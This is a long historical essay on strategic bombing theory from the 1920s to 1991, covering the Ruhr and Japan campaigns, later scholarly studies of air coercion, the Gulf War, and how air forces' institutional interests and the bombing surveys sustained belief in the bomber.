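Between March and July 1943 the RAF attacked the cities of the Ruhr, which produced much of Germany's coal and steel. The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the raids caused a shortage of steel and components and stopped the rapid growth in arms output that Speer had achieved. The official German index of arms production, with early 1942 set at 100, was 232 in May 1943 and only 231 in February 1944. Tooze thinks the RAF then made a serious mistake by turning to Hamburg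 and Berlin when it could have kept attacking the Ruhr.

The survey's figures partly support Tooze. Steel output in the Ruhr fell by about 10 per cent during the attacks and did not fully recover that year, and the steel producers attributed more of the loss to air-raid alarms than to bombs in their records. But a pause in growth can have other causes, such as labour shortages or the end of easy efficiency gains. Arms output also resumed its rise, with the index reaching 322 in July 1944. If Tooze is right, area bombing that happened to hit an industrial bottleneck did real economic harm for most of a year. That is more harm than the surveys acknowledged, though Germany could still fight on.

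Phillips O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* (2015) measures the war by equipment losses rather than battles. It counts weapons that were never built as well as those lost on the way to the front or in combat. O'Brien argues that Allied air and sea power destroyed most German equipment, much of it before it reached a battlefield. The great land battles destroyed a small part of what Germany produced. According to the American survey, Germany devoted 40 per cent of its war production to its air force, so a count of tanks and guns lost in Russia omits much of that production.

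One puzzle in the survey fits this account. Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, but only a minority of the fighters it built that summer appeared in combat, and the survey could not explain what happened to the rest. They may have crashed on the way to their bases, burned on airfields or stood idle without fuel or pilots, and some may have existed only in inflated production figures. Most of these outcomes would count as successes for air power.

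O'Brien's claim is about air and sea power together, including hunting submarines and attacking trains behind the front, so strategic bombing is only one part of it. Counting equipment also gives little weight to men, and Germany could not have lost the war while its army still held most of Europe. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, use O'Brien's work to argue that strategic bombing is highly effective in support of the other services, but they reject the idea that it wins wars by itself.

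Bombing also forced Germany to divert weapons to air defence. Richard Overy, in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), reports that anti-aircraft weapons took about 30 per cent of German gun output in 1944 and 20 per cent of heavy ammunition. By then most German fighters were at home or in the west, where they could not help the army in Russia. Bombers did not have to hit their targets to cause this diversion, so it began well before they became accurate.

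Bombing also took many men and resources from the attackers. Britain put 40 to 50 per cent of its war production into its air forces, and the British and Americans each lost about 79,000 men in the air. Nobody can say with confidence what the same resources would have achieved as landing craft, tanks or escort ships. The diversion of German guns and fighters supports the view that bombing was useful, and perhaps that the western Allies could not have invaded France without it. It does little to support Douhet's theory, because the benefit went to armies, which he thought would only have to defend.

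### Japan

Japan surrendered before anyone invaded its home islands, so it is a better case for the theory than Germany. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that nine months of air attack caused about 806,000 civilian casualties, including about 330,000 deaths. Roughly 185,000 of the casualties came from the fire raid on Tokyo that began on 9 March 1945. According to the survey, the total probably exceeded Japan's combat casualties in the whole war.

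The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) judged that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. It called air supremacy the main factor in the timing of the surrender. The survey based its opinion about what would have happened on interviews with Japanese leaders. In 1995 the historian Barton Bernstein reexamined those interviews and argued that they did not support such a confident conclusion.

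By the summer of 1945 American submarines, aircraft and mines had also cut off most of Japan's imports of fuel, food and raw materials. Bombers dropped many of the mines, but a blockade works by depriving factories and armies of supplies, not by frightening civilians. The effects of the blockade and the bombing are hard to separate, because a factory that has already run out of raw materials loses little output when a bomb destroys it.

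The effects of events in the war's last days are even harder to separate. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria the next morning, a few hours before the second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki. Japan's six-man war council split three to three over the terms for ending the war, and the emperor broke the deadlock in favour of surrender.

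Historians who stress the atomic bombs point out that the bombs shocked the emperor and his advisers and gave the army a way to yield without admitting that it had lost in battle. In his broadcast of 15 August, the emperor spoke of "a new and most cruel bomb". Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended Japanese leaders' hope that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. When the emperor addressed the armed forces two days after the broadcast, he mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. He may have given each audience the reason it would find easiest to accept. Japan had also endured months of fire raids without surrendering, so conventional bombing, whatever it contributed, did not end the war alone.

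The Diplomat's *Giulio Douhet and the End of the Pacific War* (2015) traces the fire raids and the atomic bombs directly to Douhet's theory. Douhet thought ten aircraft could destroy a circle 500 metres across. The Hiroshima bomb burned out about 4.4 square miles, equal to 58 of those circles. With the new weapon, one aircraft therefore did what Douhet would have assigned to about 580, and he had made no allowance for misses.

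Douhet turned out to be right about the atomic bomb, a weapon he had not imagined. Brodie (1946) observed in *Implications for Military Policy* that before the atomic bomb, defences could keep pace with bombers and perhaps overtake them. A defence that shot down a tenth of the attackers in each raid would soon wear out a force carrying conventional bombs, but it would still let through nine in ten bombers carrying atomic bombs, each able to destroy a city.

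But the bomb brought Douhet's kind of victory only once, over Japan, which had no atomic bomb and had already lost its navy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Later both sides built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, known as a secure second strike. From then on, neither side could expect to win by destroying the other's cities, though either could do it in a day.

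### Two studies of later wars

Most air campaigns since 1945 have used conventional bombs to make a government give something up. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty of them. Pape, in *Bombing to Win*, first published in 1996, includes detailed histories of the campaigns against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. He sorts them by how the bombing is meant to work:

| Strategy | How it is supposed to produce surrender |
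|---|---|
| Punishment | Civilians suffer until they or their government want to stop |
| Risk | The attacker raises the damage in steps, so that the enemy gives in to avoid what comes next |
| Decapitation | Attacks on leaders and communications leave the enemy unable to direct the war |
| Denial | Attacks on forces, supplies or arms factories persuade the enemy that fighting on cannot achieve its aims |

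Pape counts a campaign as a success only if the enemy gives in long before complete military defeat. The bombing of Germany failed this test because the Allied armies had to fight their way to Berlin. He finds that denial can work but the other strategies rarely do. He attributes Japan's surrender to the blockade and the Soviet attack, which showed its leaders that they could no longer defend the home islands. Even when the strategy is denial, he thinks aircraft usually do better against an army in the field than against distant factories, and that they need a ground force to exploit the damage.

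Critics doubt that Pape's categories are distinct enough to support this conclusion. An attack on a command bunker is decapitation if the target is the government and denial if the target is the army, and many bunkers serve both. Venable and Lukasik, who teach history at the US Air Force's staff college, also object to using the results as a guide to fighting wars. Bombing that makes an invasion much easier is very useful, yet it counts as a failure under Pape's test. That criticism is fair if the test is used to measure whether bombing is useful, but a test of whether bombing is decisive should count it as a failure when armies still have to finish the war.

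Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested similar ideas statistically in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001), which covers every attempt at coercion by air power between 1917 and 1999. They counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 per cent) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They then used a probit model, which estimates how each of several factors changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant.

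Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference. Attempts to make a country change its leadership failed more often. The target's type of government had no effect, which counts against the idea that bombing fails to break morale only because dictators can ignore their people. If that were the main obstacle, democracies should have given in more often than dictatorships.

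With only 53 cases, though, the study could easily miss a real but modest effect. Governments choose when to bomb, and some targets may give way before the attacker makes a formal threat, so the recorded attempts are not a random sample. Many attackers also had armies in the field, so the 36 per cent success rate does not measure what air power can do alone. The finding about civilians still counts against Douhet's theory, because it agrees with Pape's case histories and with the results of bombing Britain and Germany. Neither study covers the wars of this century, such as the air war on Iran in 2026.

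### The Gulf War and the claims for precision

The best modern case for air power came in early 1991, when the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait. They bombed for 43 days, and the main ground campaign took only the last 100 hours. Benjamin Lambeth, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, writes in the foreword to Gray's *Airpower for Strategic Effect* (2012) that this war and the next four American air campaigns, up to 2003, delivered the kind of results the early theorists had foreseen.

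Some planners had hoped that attacks on the leadership and communications in Baghdad would decide the war, but the Iraqi government kept functioning. Most of the bombing was aimed first at winning control of the air and then at the Iraqi army in Kuwait. That army was in the open desert, short of supplies and unable to move safely, which is why Pape treats the war as a model of denial. The allies still had to attack on the ground, though they met far less resistance than they had feared.

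After the war, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, checked the Pentagon's and manufacturers' claims for the new weapons against the records of the campaign. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) put the hit rate of the F-117 stealth aircraft at 41 to 60 per cent, while the Air Force and the manufacturer had reported 80 per cent. Contractors had also promised a destroyed target for every laser-guided bomb, but the allies used an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target they destroyed. Cloud, smoke and dust could block the sensors that were supposed to work in all weather.

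Defenders of the Air Force disputed GAO's conclusions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that an earlier summary of the study had created the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs did no better than older, cheaper systems. Fred Frostic, a Pentagon official quoted in The Spokesman-Review, objected that a simple comparison was unfair because the advanced aircraft had attacked the best-defended targets. GAO warned that the war's unusual conditions limited the lessons that could be drawn from it.

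Even by the corrected numbers, bombing had become far more accurate. A bomber crew in 1944 might put a fifth of its bombs within 1,000 feet of the target, while the newer weapon hit the intended building half the time. By 1991 the Air Corps Tactical School's hope of hitting a chosen factory had largely come true, some fifty years late. Knowing what to hit was harder. American planners listed 21 sites for Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and wartime assessments counted 16 as destroyed. United Nations inspectors later inspected more than 60 locations for chemical weapons, including a depot at Khamisiyah that was not on the list.

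The nearest thing to a victory by air power alone came in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Strikes on Serbian forces in Kosovo did little, and the expulsions of Albanians accelerated. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, moved towards accepting NATO's terms after the bombing shifted to targets deep in Serbia. Venable and Lukasik attribute the result to the bombing together with diplomatic and economic pressure. The case fits poorly with Pape's argument, because denial had failed and something closer to punishment seems to have helped. But NATO was a huge alliance asking a small, isolated country to give up one province, whereas air-power theorists had promised victory over a great power.

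### What survived of the original claims

| Claim | Up to 1945 | Since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers cannot be stopped | False until fighters had beaten the German air force | True of a large nuclear missile attack, or after one side wins control of the air |
| They find and hit their targets | Mostly false, improving late in the war | Largely true, if the attacker knows what to hit and the weather allows |
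| A few blows disable an industrial society | False of cities and most industries, true of German oil and transport under repeated attack while armies advanced | True with nuclear weapons |
| Frightened civilians force a surrender | False in Britain and Germany, disputed in Japan | Little support, with Serbia a partial exception |
| The war ends quickly and cheaply | False | True in a few wars against much weaker states, usually with an army at hand |

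The airmen were early about accuracy and about the bomber getting through, but they were wrong about how civilians would react to bombing, and better aircraft did not fix that error. Douhet was right that the side with command of the air has an immense advantage, as Biddle acknowledges in the Strategic Studies Institute study. Many modern defenders of air power no longer make his larger claim that it can win wars alone. Lambeth calls it absurd to judge air power by whether it can win every kind of war unaided, and blames Douhet and Mitchell for encouraging people to judge it that way.

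Being early is not much of a defence for a belief that governed spending and strategy. In the 1920s Douhet asked Italy to run down its army in favour of bombers that could not do what he promised for another twenty years, and then only with atomic bombs. The RAF sent crews to Germany in 1940 with navigation equipment that was not yet good enough for the job. A forecast that would come true in 1944 or 1991 was wrong when people had to act on it.

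## How did the air forces' own interests keep the belief alive?

Officers who promised victory by bombing were also arguing for the existence of their own service. Armies and navies could own the aircraft that spotted for their guns or scouted for their fleets, so a separate air force needed a task that neither could perform. The best candidate was to fly past the enemy's forces and win the war by attacking the country behind them. Biddle describes how this need shaped what airmen said between the wars. The British had a separate service to protect and the Americans wanted one. Both based their case on the claim that modern societies would break down under bombing, so an officer who doubted the claim weakened the case for his own service.

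The air forces' own interests cannot fully explain the belief, because the German air force became a separate service in 1935 and still prepared mainly for campaigns alongside the army. Biddle points to geography. Britain and the United States had long relied on navies and machinery instead of large standing armies, so a weapon that was expected to win wars from a distance suited them.

### The RAF's fight to survive

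After the armistice of 1918, the new RAF shrank from nearly 300,000 people to roughly a tenth of that within about a year, and the army and navy wanted their aircraft back. Trenchard had opposed a separate air force in 1917, when he commanded the army's aircraft in France, because he feared it would take aircraft from the front. As head of the RAF from 1919, he became its most determined defender.

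Trenchard needed work that the RAF could do cheaply and at once, and he found it in the empire. Mohammed Abdullah Hassan, a religious leader, had fought the British in Somaliland for two decades when, in early 1920, twelve aircraft helped to defeat him in about three weeks. Later that year a revolt in Iraq, which Britain had taken from the Ottoman Empire, cost the Treasury tens of millions of pounds. Churchill, by then colonial secretary, backed Trenchard's offer to control the country mainly from the air, and the RAF took command there in October 1922. Under this system, known as air policing or air control, officials warned a tribe or village that had refused to pay taxes or obey orders, and aircraft bombed it if it still refused. Later in the decade, British military spending in Iraq was a few million pounds a year, down from more than £20 million in 1921–22.

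The savings gave ministers a practical reason to keep the RAF, whatever they thought of its theory of war. But air policing was poor evidence about bombing an industrial state. The villages had no fighters or anti-aircraft guns, crews could find them in daylight, and armoured cars and locally recruited troops held the ground. Even so, air policing seemed to confirm Trenchard's view that bombs worked mainly through fear. Harris had commanded a squadron in Iraq. Biddle notes that vivid personal experience early in a career often outweighs later statistics, and this may have been true of officers who had watched a few bombs subdue a village.

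In 1923 the government approved a home defence force of 52 squadrons, after the Air Staff had drawn attention to the much larger French air force. Of these, 35 were to be bomber squadrons and only 17 fighter squadrons. The RAF could order twice as many bomber squadrons as fighter squadrons for a force meant to protect Britain because it taught that the best defence was to bomb the enemy first. Even with this doctrine, the RAF had the smallest budget of the three services, and governments kept postponing the scheme, which was still incomplete when Germany began to rearm.

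In 1928 Trenchard asked the heads of the army and navy to accept that an air force should attack the enemy's country directly. The naval staff objected that only defeating the enemy's armed forces would produce the political result Britain wanted. The objection was reasonable, but the navy was also competing with the RAF for money and wanted its own aircraft back. Trenchard got his way, and the RAF's War Manual of that year called the bomb "the chief weapon of an air force".

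### The American campaign for independence

American airmen belonged to the army, whose generals controlled their budget, official doctrine and promotions. In 1925 the army court-martialled Mitchell for publicly accusing the leaders of the War and Navy Departments of incompetence and negligence, and he resigned soon afterwards. Congress renamed the air service the Air Corps in 1926 but left it inside the army. In 1935 the army placed most of its combat aircraft under a single air commander, and in 1941 it created the Army Air Forces, which had much more freedom. The National Security Act of 1947 made the US Air Force a separate service.

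Airmen had much to gain from leaving the army. Meilinger, a retired Air Force colonel, calculates in *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* that the air arm received 11.9 per cent of the army's appropriations between 1919 and 1939, or 18.2 per cent including indirect spending on bases, ordnance and the like. In 1939 none of the army's 68 generals of the line came from the Air Corps. Meilinger offers these figures to show that airmen were not taking more than their share. The figures also show why an ambitious air officer would want a theory of war that justified a separate service.

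Trimble (2018), in *Air Force Strategic Bombing and Its Counterpoints*, writes that the Air Corps found strategic bombing compelling as a strategy and also "very useful as a narrative" when money was short and aviation fascinated the public. At the Air Corps Tactical School, a group of instructors later known as the Bomber Mafia treated fighters, ground attack and reconnaissance as secondary. One of them, Kenneth Walker, taught that a well-planned and well-flown air attack "cannot be stopped".

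The school sidelined Claire Chennault, who taught the course on fighters, and George Kenney, an expert on attacking ground forces. Most of the officers who led the American air forces in the Second World War studied there in the 1930s, so its teaching reached the people who later chose the targets and aircraft. Dissent did not always end a career, however. Kenney went on to command the air forces in the south-west Pacific, where he replaced high-altitude bombing with low-level attacks on ships.

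The Air Force continued to favour bombers after it became independent. In the 1950s it received a larger share of the defence budget than the army or the navy, and most of its money went to Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Trimble finds that this command dominated the Air Force's culture and aircraft purchases between the Korean and Vietnam wars. As a result, the Air Force entered Vietnam with the F-105, a fighter-bomber built to deliver nuclear weapons, and lost nearly 400 of them.

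### Were the airmen as single-minded as their critics say?

Meilinger thinks the critics exaggerate. In the Tactical School's 1935 course, the subjects called "Air Force" and "Bombardment" filled only 89 of 494 class periods, or 18 per cent. About half of the course covered subjects unrelated to aircraft, such as the other branches of the army, naval affairs and staff work. Under the army's official 1940 aviation manual, airmen were to take their targets from the field commander and give priority to defeating enemy forces.

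The count of class periods shows that the school taught much besides bombing. But if half of the 494 periods dealt with air matters, bombing took up 89 of about 247, or 36 per cent of the teaching on air warfare. Timetable hours are also weak evidence of which ideas the instructors thought most important. The official manual is weak evidence of what airmen believed, because the Air Corps had to follow army doctrine whether it agreed or not. When the air staff needed a plan for war with Germany in August 1941, four former instructors from the school wrote it, and Meilinger himself finds the plan strikingly similar to what the school had taught.

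His figures on aircraft have a similar problem. The army had only 26 B-17s when war began in Europe in September 1939, and of the 20,914 aircraft it bought over the next two years, 374 (1.8 per cent) were strategic bombers. Those bombers took a much larger share of the money, because a four-engined bomber cost many times as much as a small training aircraft. The army's leaders also controlled the purchases, and in the late 1930s they had resisted buying more B-17s. The small number of bombers therefore shows that airmen had limited power, not that they wanted few bombers.

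### How interests and expectations protect a belief

Political scientists have proposed several explanations of how an organisation can hold on to a mistaken idea without anyone intending to deceive. *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (Van Evera, 2002) starts from Aaron Wildavsky's argument that organisations turn against the people who evaluate them. An honest evaluation may threaten the jobs and status of those in charge, while the people who would gain from a better policy are often unknown or have no voice. Leaders also fear that a study will leak and critics will use it to end a policy whose faults could be fixed, so they may never ask for one. Van Evera expects evaluation to be worst in organisations that face little competition and in fields, such as defence, where officials can withhold the facts.

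The RAF fits part of this account. In peacetime it had no enemy to expose its mistakes, and it was slow to test its own bombing. The most damaging study of its accuracy, the Butt Report, came from outside the service. But the RAF did not simply silence its critics. Ludlow-Hewitt had warned that his bombers could not do what the plans required. He lost his command in April 1940 but then became the RAF's inspector-general, whose job was evaluation. Bomber Command's own scientists also confirmed Butt's findings.

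Van Evera lists Mitchell, the bomber's most famous advocate, among the evaluators whom the American military punished. The army and navy had their own interest in rejecting his claims about aircraft. Airmen who saw senior officers dismiss sound evidence could easily conclude that all criticism of the bomber came from the same prejudice.

Barry Posen and Jack Snyder ask why armed forces so often prefer to attack. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen argues that an offensive doctrine reduces uncertainty, because the attacker can plan the battle in advance, and that it justifies a larger and more independent organisation. He predicts that a service will keep such a doctrine until civilians, alarmed by a foreign threat, step in. This happened in Britain in late 1937, when Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, overruled the Air Staff and gave fighters priority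 over bombers. He did so partly because fighters were cheaper, but his decision helped to provide the force that won the Battle of Britain.

Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) explains strategy as the result of rational calculation, bias from an organisation's interests, and the simplification any large organisation needs to teach a doctrine. He expects bias to be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous and a change would threaten the organisation's sense of purpose. Planners may then come to believe a plan is possible because they need it to be. The RAF of the 1920s met both conditions, since its main evidence was a few raids from the First World War and its survival was in doubt.

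*Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive* (Carter 1998) proposes a stricter test of when a preference for attack has become irrational. The doctrine's faults must have been visible at the time, and the service must have had a chance to consider them and still rejected reform. This guards against hindsight, because historians tend to remember the few sceptics who turned out to be right and forget those who were wrong. Carter applied the test to the RAF between 1918 and 1938, and later to the Israeli and American air forces, and concluded that beliefs of this kind had distorted air doctrine. He was a serving US Air Force major, and the Air Force Historical Foundation chose his thesis as the year's best from the service's school of advanced studies. Van Evera's theory would not predict that an air force would publish such a critic.

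Mistaken beliefs can persist even when no interest sustains them. Robert Jervis argues in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information to what they already expect. This is often sensible, since nobody could function if every surprising report overturned their beliefs, but it lets a mistaken belief survive many small contradictions. Biddle finds the same habit among airmen. The British and Americans held exercises between the wars, but chose rules and assumptions that favoured the bomber. They dismissed unexpected results from the Spanish Civil War on the grounds that it was not a war between first-class powers.

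Some people believed in the bomber but gained nothing from it. Baldwin wanted to abolish air forces, and London's psychiatrists had no stake in the RAF's budget, yet they too expected bombing to be catastrophic. This supports Jervis's emphasis on expectations, which explain why so many people accepted the forecasts. But civilians got many of their figures from the Air Staff, which had both an interest in the answer and the best opportunity to check it. That interest helps to explain why the experts did so little to test the forecasts.

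### Was the bombing survey assessment or advocacy?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey was the largest attempt to check the airmen's claims, and it found that air power had been decisive in western Europe. The Army Air Forces helped design the survey while they were preparing to ask for independence from the Army. Their commander, General Henry Arnold, expected its findings on Europe to become the basis for national policy on air power.

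Gentile (2000) argues in *Investigating Oneself* that the airmen built their theory into the survey's questions and structure. The survey's divisions studied industries and transport, the targets that American doctrine favoured, and it treated morale mainly as an influence on how well Germans worked. Gentile thinks the airmen had learned from an earlier study. In late 1943 Arnold asked a committee of eminent historians whether bombing could force Germany out of the war in the first three months of 1944. They said it could not. Major General Laurence Kuter complained of "a cold, factual, unimaginative report". When the Army Air Forces began to staff the survey a year later, they chose economists, industrialists and technical experts instead of historians.

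This episode is less damning than it sounds. Arnold sent the historians' report to President Roosevelt rather than suppressing it. The historians had recommended morale as the best target, which the survey's later evidence from Germany did not support, so airmen had reasons other than pride to dislike their advice. A study of an industrial economy would also need economists, whoever designed it.

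Gentile's evidence is stronger on the survey's work in Japan, where an air force general, Orvil Anderson, and a rear admiral, Ralph Ofstie, each tried to shape the conclusions to favour his own service. Paul Nitze, the survey's vice-chairman, revised the summary report at least five times. The survey's chairman, Franklin D'Olier, allowed Anderson to publish a report claiming that air power had "dominated" the Pacific war, although Nitze and Ofstie objected. The summary report recommended a third military department alongside the army's and the navy's. In July 1947 D'Olier told Nitze that, according to the secretary of war, witnesses had repeatedly cited the survey in the hearings on reorganising the armed forces.

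Others have defended the survey's independence. David MacIsaac, who wrote the first full history of it in 1976, accepted that its civilian leadership had made it impartial. In *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, a review of Gentile's later book on the survey, Meilinger (2001) points out that most of the directors had little previous connection with aviation. The head of the survey said the airmen had never shown "the slightest inclination to interfere with us". Meilinger also doubts that anyone could have manipulated men like Nitze, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the lawyer George Ball, and he notes that Gentile does not dispute the survey's findings. Gentile was an army officer when he wrote, so he and Meilinger both came from services with a stake in the argument.

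Many of the US Strategic Bombing Survey's findings were unwelcome to air forces, including the poor results of the attacks on ball-bearing plants. In American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024), a former member of the survey recalls that the RAF's raids on Hamburg eased the city's labour shortage, because people who had worked in its banks, restaurants and shops could move to the shipyards. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), General Carl Spaatz, who had commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, supposedly refused to read the survey.

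Advocates probably would not have published such findings if they had controlled the whole survey. The detailed reports on Germany therefore look more like assessment than advocacy. Advocacy had more influence on the choice of questions, on the summaries from Japan and on how airmen used the results. That influence mattered because few members of Congress would have read hundreds of technical reports, while a short verdict that air power was decisive could reach many more people.

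The Air Force did not order a comparable study after Korea or Vietnam, where its results were disappointing. Its staff thought one unnecessary for Korea because most of the bombing there had been tactical. It next commissioned a large civilian-led study after its success in the Gulf War of 1991. Colonel John Warden, who had conceived the air campaign, proposed the study shortly before the bombing began. Four wars are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the idea that a service prefers to evaluate its successes. But Gentile finds that the Gulf War analysts guided the airmen towards the analysts' own conclusions, sometimes against resistance, so a study that a service pays for can still be independent.

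### Sincere belief and convenient belief

Critics sometimes show that airmen benefited from a theory and then suggest that they promoted it for personal gain. The Stimson Center's *The Future of American Airpower* (2026) portrays Mitchell as an ambitious officer who hoped to lead a new service. He may have been, but he also damaged his career by publicly attacking his superiors, which suggests that promotion was not his only concern.

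Airmen sometimes gave the public a convenient reason instead of their real one. In the 1930s few Americans would have paid for bombers to attack foreign cities, so the Air Corps justified the long-range B-17 largely as a defence against enemy fleets, while its school taught officers to attack an enemy's industry. This misled the public about the aircraft's purpose, but it does not show that airmen doubted what bombers could do. Walker, who had taught that a good attack would always get through, died leading a daylight raid in the Pacific in January 1943. Ira Eaker, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, expected well-flown formations to lose 5 per cent of their aircraft or fewer over Germany, and sent his crews out on that assumption.

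Biddle concludes that deliberate misrepresentation was less common than people letting their interests affect how they read the evidence, without fully noticing. Peirse, for example, objected to the Butt Report on the grounds that if so few crews were finding their targets, Bomber Command could not have done the damage "known to have been achieved". But the evidence for that damage came mostly from the crews' own reports, which Butt had just shown to be unreliable and which Peirse himself had doubted less than a year earlier.

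## How was the theory restated so that failures did not count against it?

Peirse disputed Butt's figures, but his superiors in London mostly accepted them. Portal thought the figures might be "wide of the mark", yet he told Churchill that bombing accurately at night was perhaps the greatest operational problem the RAF faced. The Air Staff improved navigation and chose larger targets, but it did not ask again whether bombing would win the war. Over the next year its members and supporters changed the target, the date and the promised result, but kept asking for a huge force of heavy bombers.

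### From oil plants to whole towns

The Air Staff had already given up one plan that year. In January 1941 it had proposed to destroy Germany's seventeen main synthetic oil plants in four months. The planners allowed 200 sorties for each plant, or 3,400 in all. They assumed that half the aircraft would find their targets and bomb them with an error of no more than 300 yards. Portal assured Churchill that the plan rested on experience of night operations. But photographs taken on Christmas Eve 1940 had shown no major damage at two oil plants in Gelsenkirchen, on which crews had supposedly dropped 262 tons of high explosive. By April the Air Staff thought the usual error was nearer 1,000 yards, which made the plan hopeless.

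Because the planners had written down their assumptions, other people could check them. Portal sensibly concluded in July that even the best economic target was "not worth pursuing if it is not tactically attainable". This favoured larger targets, and after the Butt Report a month later, the only ones large enough to hit were whole towns.

The Air Ministry's bombing planners finished a new scheme on 22 September 1941. They took as their model the German raid on Coventry, which they put at one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. After four or five such raids, they supposed, all activity in a town would stop, and after a sixth the town would be "beyond all hope of recovery". They chose 43 German towns with 15 million people between them and worked out the force they needed:

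1. One ton for every 800 people comes to 18,750 tons a month.
2. If only a quarter of the aircraft attack the right place, the bombers must set out with 75,000 tons.
3. At three tons per aircraft, that means 25,000 sorties.
4. A squadron of 16 aircraft can fly 100 sorties a month, so the job needs 250 squadrons, or 4,000 bombers.

Portal sent the scheme to Churchill on 25 September and suggested that 4,000 bombers could break Germany in six months. Bomber Command seldom had many more than 400 aircraft ready for operations in 1942.

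The planners had learned from the Butt report and expected three aircraft in four to miss. Their weakest claim was that damage would build up from one raid to the next. Coventry had recovered in 35 days, and the scheme allowed about a month between raids, so each town would have been nearly back to normal when the bombers returned. Nobody had seen a town suffer six raids on the Coventry scale, so the planners were guessing at what the sixth would do.

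Churchill replied two days later that it was "very disputable" whether bombing by itself would be decisive. He wrote that everything learned since the war began showed that people had greatly exaggerated its effects. He expected bombing to be "a heavy and I trust a seriously increasing annoyance".

In September Portal had presented bombing as sufficient to win the war. A week later, in his answer of 2 October, he defended it as necessary, reminding Churchill that Britain could not hope for victory until heavy bombing had worn down Germany's morale and material strength. The Chiefs of Staff and Churchill had often accepted this, and Britain had planned its war production around it. The Air Staff settled on the weaker claim that even if bombing did not knock Germany out, it would let British forces return to the Continent. The Chiefs of Staff had written much the same in July. Both claims supported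 the same request for bombers, so evidence against the stronger claim no longer threatened the request.

Churchill let the building programme continue. He objected only to the Air Staff's "unbounded confidence" and its habit of expressing that confidence in arithmetic. The Air Staff admitted in reply that its pre-war estimates had been largely "crystal gazing".

Airmen also pushed back the promised date. They had once looked to 1941 as the year Bomber Command would become a war-winning force, but by that November they were looking to 1943. A. V. Hill mocked this in the House of Commons in February 1942, when he referred to the fate that awaited Berlin next year and added, "it is always next year". Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reproduces the passage.

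### The dehousing paper

On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of the bombing. The next day Portal added a note clarifying that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. The policy was already in force on 30 March, when Cherwell sent Churchill the minute now known as the dehousing paper.

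Cherwell started from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns, where a ton of bombs on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected a British bomber to fly about 14 sorties in its life, carrying three tons each time, and so to drop about 40 tons, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, the total would be 200,000 tons, enough on Cherwell's figures to make at least 20 million of the towns' roughly 22 million residents homeless. Cherwell thought that losing a home hurt morale more than losing friends or even relatives, and he saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

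Portal and the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing". They also told Churchill that it held only if Britain built the bombers, each bomber survived 13 or 14 sorties, half the bombs hit their targets, and nobody diverted the force to other work.

Sir Henry Tizard, a scientist who advised the Air Ministry, doubted the first three. The official programme provided 8,115 aircraft for Bomber Command, but experience suggested that industry would deliver only about 85 per cent of them, or 7,000. Cherwell's calculation also required every bomber to fly all 14 of its sorties by mid-1943, so all 10,000 would be gone by then and the force would be no larger than when it started. Tizard therefore halved the tonnage. He also thought that a quarter of the bombs would hit the towns, not half, which left 50,000 tons instead of Cherwell's 200,000. The physicist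 Patrick Blackett, who had just taken charge of operational research for the navy, thought Cherwell's estimate was 600 per cent too high. In February, according to Weapons and Warfare, Blackett had calculated that future bombing would kill no more than one German for every five tons of bombs.

Both critics wanted more aircraft for the war at sea, and Blackett worked for the Admiralty, so they too had interests at stake, but their arithmetic was better than Cherwell's. Cherwell replied to Tizard that he had used round figures partly to save Churchill the trouble of doing sums, and that even the lower tonnage would be "catastrophic" for Germany. Tizard did not deny this. He did not oppose the bombing policy in principle, but he thought that three or four times the damage done to Hull and Birmingham would not be decisive, and that Britain might meanwhile lose the war in some other way.

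The two men mostly argued about tonnage, but the claim that homelessness would lead to surrender was more doubtful. According to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official history of its air force, closer study of the same towns Cherwell had used as evidence showed that neither single raids nor series of raids had caused panic, and that Hull and Birmingham had lost no more than 5 per cent of their production to bombing. An analyst who had argued from the bombing of Bristol that morale was more vulnerable than factories changed his mind and concluded that the RAF should aim to destroy the factories. Portal and Harris were more encouraged by prisoners' statements, newspapers in neutral countries and agents' reports, which suggested that German morale could crack.

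In late April 1942 the RAF raided the port of Rostock on four successive nights and destroyed 70 per cent of the old town, but the city's Heinkel aircraft works was back at full production within three days.

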